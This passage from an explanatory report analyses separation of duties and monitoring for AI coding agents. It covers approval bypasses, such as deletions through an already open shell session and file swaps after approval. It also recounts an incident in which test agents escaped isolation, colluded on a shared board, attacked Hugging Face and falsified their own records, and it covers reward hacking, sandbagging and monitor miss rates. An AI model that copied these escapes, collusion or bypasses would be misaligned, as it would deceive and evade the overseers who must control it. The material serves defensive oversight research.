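If the bank in design B hires a second case handler with the same direct access, either of them can pay alone, so m̄ is still 1. The bank has doubled the number of people who could steal without adding any separation. Chen and colleagues call this replication. Extra staff can weaken design C too. If the bank hires a second reviewer and lets case handlers choose which one checks their work, m̄ stays at 2, but a dishonest case handler can pick the more careless reviewer.

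Chen and colleagues also score each participant. For participant p and a list of n outcomes,

a(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x),

where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x and in which p is needed. An outcome that p cannot help bring about adds nothing. In design B the case handler scores 1, and still scores 1 after the bank hires a copy. The required reviewer in design C reduces the score to ½.

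They then applied the method to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, with a list of 599 outcomes. These are some of the 13 settings they compared:

| Setting | Possible outcomes | Outcomes one participant can bring about alone | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
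| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |

The names of the settings are a poor guide to what they do. Codex's Full Access setting adds only two outcomes, despite its name, and its main effect is to remove the second participant from 279 others. OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor but leaves it the shell, a program that runs typed commands, which the agent can use to change the same files. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the shell, and most outcomes become impossible.

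Replication is common in these products. A Codex agent can start others with the same permissions, and each scores 0.764 under the approval setting, as the original does. OpenCode's helper agent Explore, whose job is to look around a codebase, can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself.

An approval rule also fails to separate duties if the agent can get the same result another way. Codex normally sends certain deletions for review, but Chen and colleagues found that the agent could make the same deletions through a shell session it had already opened, where Codex did not apply the rule again. The agent could then delete files inside its workspace without review, though it still needed a reviewer's approval to delete files elsewhere because the sandbox blocked those deletions. OpenCode had a similar gap and no sandbox, so its agent could delete files without review even outside the workspace.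 Chen and colleagues reported the gaps privately to both developers in September 2026.

The method counts a reviewer as a separate participant even if the reviewer approves everything or runs on the same model as the agent it reviews, which limits what the method can show about self-approval. Gemini CLI's figure of 2.84 means that nearly three participants must take part on average, but their judgements may not be independent. Reviewers may also be able to act alone. The model that reviews requests in Codex's automatic setting could bring about 134 outcomes by itself, 104 of which only involved reading information.

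### Approving the exact files

An approval offers little protection if the agent can change the work afterwards. Jing's first version recorded what an agent intended to do but did not check the file it would run, so an agent could get approval, replace the file and run the replacement. In a real test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file.

The repair uses a hash, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. The executor now calculates the hash just before running the file and stops if it differs from the approved one. None of the seven swaps ran after the repair. In the wider benchmark, the system blocked 61% of attacks on the approval process without this check and 90% with it.

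The xz backdoor of 2024 shows why it matters exactly which files are reviewed. xz is a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Its source code was public, but the archive that the project released for others to build and install differed from that source, and the difference helped to activate a backdoor. People who reviewed only the public source did not see everything that would run. If the systems that installed xz had accepted only files whose hashes matched the reviewed source, they would have rejected the altered archive. The hash would not have helped if a reviewer had approved the altered archive, because a matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe, only that it hasn't changed.

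In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) build a system for running agents around the rule that nobody who writes something that will take effect may also authorise it. One party writes a file but cannot run it, another approves the file by its hash, and a third can run the approved file but cannot change it.

L3M's simplest example is a Makefile, a list of commands for building a program. An agent may edit the Makefile, but only a human can approve it. The approval covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and L3M stores the approval where no agent can write. If an agent changes any of these files, the approval lapses. The agent cannot get around this by starting another agent, because that agent cannot approve a Makefile either.

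Two agents can also split the work of building and running a program. The builder downloads the public components the program needs, then loses its network connection before it can see the private source code. It compiles the program but has no permission to run the result. Compiling can itself execute code, so the builder also needs a sandbox. The runner receives the compiled program, identified by its hash, cannot alter it and can write only to a new output folder. A malicious instruction that reaches the builder can still corrupt the program.

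L3M also restricts how agents start and message other agents. An agent can start others, but the software refuses to give a new agent more authority than its parent has, and no agent can extend its own permissions. By default, two agents with the same parent cannot message each other. These limits would make it harder for an agent to do what Anthropic's incident investigator did, although an administrator could still connect two agents that should be kept separate.

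The same separation can protect secrets. One agent reads a company's private code but has no network access, while another searches the internet but cannot see the code. They communicate only by message. If the first agent's messages always total k bytes, the second agent's web traffic can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it searches. This assumes that the timing and number of messages reveal nothing and that the agents share no other channel. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on k.

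Eisenach and colleagues wrote the system in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. They proved that several of its restrictions hold, including the one on a new agent's permissions. The proofs cover individual checks. The researchers argue that the checks work together as intended, but have not proved it.

### What still depends on judgement

Permissions can guarantee that a checker takes part and that nobody alters the work afterwards, but they cannot guarantee that the checker is right.

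| Design | What permissions enforce | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | The rules apply to every action, and each approval works once and for one file | Whether the rules cover the danger, and how a person answers "ask" |
| Write, approve, run | The writer cannot run the file, and any change cancels the approval | Whether the approver noticed that the file was harmful |
| Critic with a veto | The writer cannot release its own work | Whether the critic recognises a mistake |

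In L3M, a reviewer model with no tools checks actions that cannot be undone and have no limit on their reach. It reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it. The agent can accept an objection, choose a safer method or defend the action. If the two models still disagree after another round, a human decides. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra defence and rely on permissions to limit what agents can do.

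Their test supports that caution. The worker was Claude Opus 5 and the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the same model family. The reviewer immediately judged about two-thirds of shell commands safe. When it objected and the dispute went to a second round, it changed its verdict to safe about nine times in ten. Many of its objections may have been mistaken, since the tasks were ordinary. But the researchers planted no harmful commands, so the test cannot show whether the reviewer gives way as easily when it is right. The check is also primed, because the reviewer reads the agent's reason before deciding.

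*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that gives the checking models more authority. The researchers work for Isotopes AI and evaluated the company's own system for analysing financial data. A planner writes the conditions the finished work must meet, and the user approves the plan. Writer agents then produce the analysis. Critics running on other vendors' models check it against the conditions, and any critic can reject it. A writer cannot declare its own work finished, even if it passes automated tests. If the critics keep rejecting the work, the system returns to the user for a new plan.

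Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.1% over 522 customer sessions. The successes include 130 sessions in which the critics passed the work at the first attempt. The critics sent work back in the other 392, and users eventually accepted the result in 351 of those (about 90%) and rejected it in 41. The critic that reads code was responsible for 337 of the 351 recoveries, so the figures provide little evidence about the value of having several critics.

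These results do not give the critics' miss rate, because a user may accept a wrong figure without noticing. Some of the work the critics sent back may also have been correct, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often this happened.

The full team and a single agent also each did a task with a known answer, matching nine invoices to a company's expenses. The team was right in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in 6 of 10. If the two were equally accurate, the team would lead by at least this much about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Asking the single agent to check its own work made its results worse. In three of five trials where it had started with the right answer, it switched to a wrong one.

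Repeated attempts can weaken a veto. If a critic wrongly passes a bad draft 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent, a writer that submits six bad drafts has a 74% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8⁶). In 109 of the company's sessions, the work went through at least six extra rounds. Most writers will improve their drafts between rounds, but a writer trying to deceive the critic can use each rejection to learn what the critic looks for. Limiting the number of rounds would help.

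### Delay, blocked work and upkeep

A process that cannot continue without approval turns some hidden errors into visible stoppages. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, a proposed language for writing down such rules, model this exchange. Suppose that K checkers each miss a share p of defects, and that a share ρ of cases falls in a blind spot they all have in common. If a defect gets through only when every checker misses it, the probability is

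P(all miss) = ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴷ.

For two checkers, this is the same as the formula for their joint miss rate, with ρ in place of r. Three checkers that each miss 20% of defects would together miss 0.8% if they were independent. If ρ is 0.3, they miss 6.6%.

Prifti and colleagues apply this to a project with five stages, each of which has a 10% chance of introducing a defect. Without checks, 41% of projects would have at least one defect. With the three checkers at every stage, and repairs that fail 10% of the time, about 3% would finish with a hidden defect and about 5% would stop and wait for a person. The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out stoppages caused by false alarms.

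They also report an experiment on fixing real software bugs. Giving the model a method as written instructions brought no improvement. When software made the model follow the method, with checks and retries, the share of bugs fixed rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, but a weak model that fixed only about 15% of bugs on its own gained nothing. Like Jing's test of instructions, this result favours enforcing a process over describing it in a prompt.

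Measured overhead varies with the kind of check. Prifti and colleagues found that enforcing the rules took about 1% as long as the models took to respond, though only in simulation. Jing's gate uses no language model, so its decisions add almost no overhead. Review by a model adds much more. In L3M, it added a median of 8.6 seconds to each command the reviewer examined and increased the model calls per task by about 85%. In the 392 sessions where Isotopes AI's critics rejected work, repeat attempts used 39% of the credits customers paid. This added 63% to the cost of the first attempts, which already included the critics' first reading.

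Blocking an agent's actions can prevent it from completing tasks, not just delay it. Eisenach and colleagues ran L3M on 37 command-line tasks with and without a shell. With a shell and no review, it solved 41.7% within three attempts. Without the shell, when the agent could take only actions that were reversible or limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Reviewing shell commands made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved. For ordinary work, then, removing a powerful tool reduced the number of tasks solved more than reviewing its use did, but review offers weaker protection.

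Somebody also has to maintain the rules. Human approvers in L3M must reread a Makefile after every edit, and administrators of Jing's system must keep the gate's list of folders consistent with the sandbox's. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 31% of the records disappeared. Adding a lock stopped the losses but made each write take about four and a half times as long.

Jing found four faults in the system by running attacks and none by reviewing the design. One fault made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, which made it look strict in the overall results. Another let an agent reuse an old approval without anything unusual appearing in the log. A company that adopts such a design should test it with real attempts to break the rules, and with harmless tasks it should allow, each time the company changes an agent's tools or permissions.

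## The Hugging Face incident: AI analysts reading AI agents' records

Companies use permissions and approvals to prevent agents from taking harmful actions. When these controls fail, somebody has to work out from the records what the agents did.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had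 released to the public.

### How METR investigated

The figures for the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

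OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote to itself. It also gave them a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split up to post, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Reading all 1,300 transcripts, even at one million tokens each, would take one person more than 30 working years.

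The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free access, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by topic. They could not use the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The AI analysts worked in two stages. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as joining the attack or deceiving people, Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote a summary for the investigators. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators had little time to read the results.

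If Sol left a passage off its list, a person would probably never see it. The voting in Anthropic's code review has the same limit, since the voters cannot catch a bug that no agent reported.

### What people checked by hand

The investigators read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. The analysts had picked out most of those parts, but the investigators chose some at random and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. Greenblatt wrote on X that the investigators did their best to check the most important claims manually. They also asked the analysts to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge it.

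Some checks did not depend on the analysts' judgement. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the analysts wrote a program to estimate the times. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI had initially given them about 285, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and asked an analyst to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. In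 that set, an analyst traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them.

In the same episode, an AI analyst had overlooked three of the six authors it could have found, which is a rare measurement of an AI analyst's miss rate. The sample is tiny, but it shows why an analyst's failure to find something was weak evidence that it wasn't there.

### METR's warnings about its analysts

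Wijk and colleagues warned that their AI analysts had probably made errors nobody caught. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A later search specifically for falsified entries found them in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), but it missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests.

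The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. But without AI, the investigators could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time they had.

The investigators also warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

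Reading an agent's transcript resembles a primed check, because the transcript contains the agent's justification for each step. An AI analyst could instead judge the agent's actions before reading its justifications.

The last warning was that the method would have failed if the analysts had deliberately deceived the investigators. This was an obvious concern with Sol, because other copies of it had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed one.

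### Redwood's part in the investigation

Redwood also published the findings, but it did no separate investigation that could confirm METR's. It contributed Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR and did most of the transcript analysis. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it may seem.

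In his personal account, which was blunter than the joint one, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but their output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators did not learn about the falsified records or how the agents had organised their work until the third visit, and they understood much of this only on its last day.

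### Shared aims and shared blind spots

An investigator may hear that nothing is wrong either because the checker shares the maker's blind spots and did not notice the problem, or because it shares the maker's aims and left the problem out of its report. These two failures need different remedies.

Investigators can use seeded flaws to find a checker's blind spots, then give it better instructions, more evidence or more time. This would not help much if the checker was withholding what it found. Such a checker might report every seeded flaw, because it loses nothing by doing so, and stay silent only when a real case matters to it.

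Rotation and random pairing make it harder for people to collude, but two copies of a model may not need any contact to help each other. If training has given both a tendency to help other agents, each can act on it without an agreement or a bribe, and replacing one copy with another doesn't help because the new copy has the same tendency.

The incident gives some reason to take this concern seriously. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in, partly to help their "peers". One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The analysts found no agents that tried to warn a person, though between three and six briefly considered it.

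That is still not evidence that Sol protected those agents when it later read their transcripts. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to believe that the analysts would sabotage the investigation. *How good are slop-vestigators?*, a later experiment, tested for one form of protection. Researchers gave twelve models the records of a different message board, which OpenAI agents had left on a German wiki, and asked each model to work out what had happened. They scored each report mainly on how many of 38 findings from a human investigation it contained. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although in some runs it handed the task to an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%.

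OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. To test whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the researchers changed the names in the records so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. If they had been, they should have been more willing to blame Anthropic. Sol's score on these findings rose from 15% to 24%, but OpenAI's models on average showed no increase, and the researchers found no statistically significant loyalty to one company. They put the chance of a cover-up at about 5%.

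A shared blind spot, or shared caution about accusing anyone, explains the result better than a shared aim does. One reader objected that a model might recognise its own family's writing style even after the names had changed. The researchers thought this unlikely but had not tested it. Whatever the cause, an investigator who used only OpenAI's models would have been less likely to get the right explanation. Adding another company's model is a sensible precaution but not always possible, because Claude Fable 5.1 refused the task.

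In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), the economists Gans and Holden describe another difficulty with deliberate misconduct: stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. They point out that many agents in the incident already had the answers to their tests. These agents kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they got the answers, although OpenAI's scoring software made no such check.

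Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives and agents cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to reduce what agents gain from misconduct, for example by giving them credit for stopping. Such credit could have mattered in OpenAI's test, where an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way.

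People can guard against a deceptive analyst by reading transcripts that software selects at random, but this is slow when transcripts are long. Because 7% of the transcripts have falsified entries, a person would need to read about 40 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those, which would take a year of full-time work at 50 hours per transcript.

### A test with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of what the agents did in July, so METR could not calculate how much its analysts missed overall. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled for two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model altered the program that graded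 its work so that every answer would pass. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can.

The transcripts came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR's staff and contractors had reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed at least one of the behaviours METR was looking for. The reward hacking had occurred naturally. To produce examples of sandbagging, METR instructed a Claude model to underperform, then had another Claude model remove mentions of those instructions from the first model's written reasoning.

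Hall and Thompson tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. An auditor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the researcher sets the threshold score for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that the auditor flags.

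At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. METR's best monitors had caught 87% and 78% respectively in 2025, at the same false-positive rate. METR had chosen that rate because it produced roughly as many false alarms as its staff could handle. The auditors still made surprising mistakes. In METR's test, one monitor gave a suspicion score of zero to an agent that had tampered with the clock used to time its program.

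The figure for sandbagging is probably too high for real cases. METR warned that its prompted examples were often obvious, and it found no severe natural ones to test. Real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. In separate tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) questioned models in several ways, including with prompts meant to make them admit to sandbagging, but no method reliably distinguished sandbagging models from harmless ones.

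Detection also depends on what the auditor can read. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, its monitors became worse at finding sandbagging but not at finding reward hacking. An analyst that judges the actions first should therefore read the reasoning afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening, so the reasoning may become less useful.

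### One bad transcript in 1,000

Even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, and 1 in 1,000 shows sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% will flag 80 of the 100 bad transcripts. It will also flag 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 4,995. Of the 5,075 transcripts it flags, only 1.6% are bad. If a person took half an hour to check each flag, the work would take more than 2,500 hours, and the 20 bad transcripts the auditor missed would still be among the 94,925 it didn't flag.

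If a share b of transcripts is bad, the auditor catches a share d of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are correct is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The table applies this to 100,000 transcripts, with d at 80% and f at 5%.

| Bad transcripts | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
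| 1 in 100 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

METR's investigation was close to the top row, because more than half of the agents in its transcripts had joined the attack. Routine monitoring of agents that mostly behave well would be much closer to the bottom row.

Catching more of the bad transcripts does little to solve this problem. If the auditor caught all 100 instead of 80, the share of correct flags would rise only from 1.6% to 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and the auditor still caught 80, about 44% of flags would be correct. In practice, a stricter threshold for flagging would also make the auditor miss more bad transcripts.

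A company can ask another model to review each flag. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used instructions drafted with Claude Fable to find misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical reviewer of the severe cases. If the reviewer had the same error rates as the first auditor but its errors were unrelated, 64 correct flags and about 250 false alarms would remain, so 20% of the remaining flags would be correct. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.5 for both good and bad transcripts, about 2,600 false alarms would remain and fewer than 3% of the remaining flags would be correct. Hall and Thompson plan to study whether auditors favour models from their own company.

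Training an auditor to find more misbehaviour can also increase false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) report that an auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings when they rewarded it for how worrying its findings were. Giving a human supervisor a large reward for accusations carries the same risk. Rosu and Wang kept false alarms low by including harmless models in the training, so that the auditor also had to learn when to report nothing.

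An imperfect auditor can still be useful to people if it ranks the most suspicious transcripts first. In an Anthropic test with three saboteur models, the automated auditor exposed only one by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

### Estimating a rate

Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were not suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but could be extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate does not require anyone to know which transcripts are bad. If the auditor flags a share q of all transcripts, the share that is bad is

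b = (q − f) / (d − f).

If 12.5% of transcripts are flagged, with a detection rate (d) of 80% and a false-positive rate (f) of 5%, about 10% are bad. False alarms don't distort this estimate as long as the company knows how many to expect. If the false-positive rate were really 5.1% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate would rise only from 10% to 10.1%.

The formula is much less reliable for rare behaviour. If 1 transcript in 1,000 were bad, the same small error in the false-positive rate would produce an estimate of 2.3 in 1,000, more than twice the true rate. The company would do better to have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. If they read 500 of the 5,075, they should find about 8 bad ones, which implies about 80 among all those flagged. Because the auditor catches only 80% of bad transcripts, the estimated total is about 100. This estimate is rough, since a random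 sample could easily contain 4 or 12 bad transcripts instead of 8, but it requires people to read only about a tenth of the flagged transcripts.

The definition of the behaviour can matter more than either kind of error. When METR's analysts looked for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts, they counted at least 20% of agents under a strict reading of the question and about 50% under earlier, looser versions.

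AI analysts were therefore better suited to some of METR's questions than to others. A few mistakes would barely change the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack, but a single missed case would overturn a finding that no agent had erased part of its record. Wijk and colleagues found no such case and rightly wrote that they could not rule one out.

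## AI research inside the developers: who does the work and who reviews it

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to read from one incident. AI companies have to check what their own agents do every day, and they have far more records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Some of these systems write code or prepare data for the next model, and others check the results.

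### Work, review and decisions

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive and unauthorised behaviour in AI models, calls this process "handoff". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides it into work, review and decisions, and relies mostly on what the companies have chosen to publish.

| | What agents can take over | Position in November 2026 |
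|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing research code, filtering training data, scoring a model's answers during training | Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges. OpenAI's research staff use 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday |
| Review | Watching other agents for harmful behaviour, checking their plans and results | Automated monitors read most of the activity, and people read a very small selection |
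| Decisions | Choosing research questions and experiments, approving large training runs and releases | People still set the overall direction and approve the most serious steps |

The amount of code agents write is a poor measure of how much they control. Anthropic also rates its research tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, an agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise it and approve the result. The share of work at that level or above rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported no area of research in which Claude was fully autonomous.

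An average can hide an area that people have left entirely to agents. Suppose a company has four research projects of equal size. Agents lead 25% of tasks on average if they lead a quarter of the tasks in each project, but also if they lead every task in one project and none in the others. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately any project in which agents lead every task.

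Review is under pressure because it slows everything else down. If people's steps take up a share h of the original time, and agents do the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If agents work ten times as fast as people, the whole process runs 3.6 times as fast when people still do 20% of the work, 5.3 times as fast when they do 10%, and 10 times as fast when they do none. Each further cut of the same size in the human share brings a larger gain. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

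Pistillo and colleagues fear what they call a misalignment cycle, in which an agent with harmful aims could influence the training of its successor and then sabotage the tests that should reveal the problem. The successor could do the same with greater ability. The idea is not far-fetched, because traits can pass through training data that looks harmless. But the agent would have to get past the monitors, the tests and the people who approve releases, and the paper gives no estimate of how likely that is. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject, having launched a product for monitoring coding agents in February, according to Inc. Russia.

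### Where the percentages come from

Anthropic checks its internal agents mainly after they have acted. Claude models read the transcripts and flag anything that looks harmful. Automated steps then discard common kinds of false alarm and summarise the rest, and researchers read the most worrying cases.

Pistillo and colleagues report that about 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that people read about 50 of them. The first figure comes from a post Anthropic published in September, and the second from the company's risk reports. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that researchers reviewed "on the order of 50" a week, although a later passage mentions around 30 summaries. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the figure in the August report is also about 50.

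Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it from the share that monitors flag. That share is one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

Monitors escalated an inferred 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. If the percentages are based on these escalations, there were between 10 million and 100 million sessions.

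| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that reach people | About 50 a week | About 46 a week |
| What they are a share of | Transcripts on the internal platform that staff use most | Internal sessions in which agents write code |
| Share | 0.00005–0.0001% | 0.001–0.01% |

OpenAI's share is at least ten times as high as Anthropic's, but the weekly number of cases is almost the same. The shares differ because the totals differ, and the companies may count those totals differently. OpenAI's figure also covers cases of a certain severity, while Anthropic's covers everything that researchers read, including false alarms. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the two companies.

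### Transcripts outside the total

Anthropic's April update stated that its routine monitoring did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Other monitors watched the reinforcement learning. In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

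That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not a demanding test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

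Extending the monitoring beyond the main platform was a better remedy than reading more of that platform's transcripts. Reading ten times as many would probably not have exposed these incidents any sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents by the end of August.

### Why a small human share can still be enough

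Suppose that 10 of the 50 million transcripts in a week show serious misconduct. If people read 50 at random, or 0.0001% of the total, the chance that they see any of the 10 is about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that people still read 50, but monitors flag 90% of the bad transcripts, the filters pass on 80% of those, and people recognise 90% of the bad ones they read. On average they will find about 6.5 of the 10 (10 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9).

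How much each stage misses matters more than the volume it handles, but companies have published much less about it. Anthropic's April update includes one small test of the filters. Staff took five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving agent, and mixed them into a day's ordinary traffic. The filters passed four of the five on for further review. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on what they caught.

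The update also describes real cases in which the process alerted researchers to several of the most dangerous actions by Mythos Preview, and to some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But on two occasions the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and although monitors flagged both cases, neither reached a person. Anthropic thinks the filters that select flagged cases for human review gave priority to other kinds of risk.

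The monitors and the agents were both Claude models, so Anthropic also looked for signs that they were covering for each other. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check its training monitors and some of its automated tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without relying on a model's score, using random sampling, keyword searches and other methods. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. The transcripts chosen without a model's score are the better evidence, because a monitor that hid misconduct could not have kept them from the researchers. But even these are weak evidence about rare failures, which a random sample will usually miss.

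People at Anthropic also see agents' work outside this process when they use an agent's results or approve its code changes, as in the Claude Code team's system of risk levels. The human share of "less than 0.01%" does not count this review. However, an engineer who approves a change mostly checks whether it works, and may never see the transcript that shows how the agent produced it.

### A hazard analysis of a typical developer

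Monitors, filters, reviewers and release managers may each work as intended and still produce a bad result together. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have methods for studying such failures, and Carlucci and colleagues applied three of them to a company whose AI agents write its internal code.

The researchers invented a generic company, using legislation, research and material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company has reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human code review, limits on what agents may run, and a process for handling incidents. In one part of the analysis, the researchers identified 15 "controllers", meaning people or systems that can direct or restrict something. Six are human, five are AI models and four are other software.

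Each method looks for a different kind of problem:

| Method | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Does the plan give every duty an owner and a way to learn whether it worked? | Nobody is named as responsible for pausing a model |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | What happens if an instruction is missing, wrong, late or ends too soon? | The safety team shuts an agent down after it has done the damage |
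| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Can ordinary variations in people's work combine into a hazard? | Reviewers have more changes to read just as managers relax the agents' permissions |

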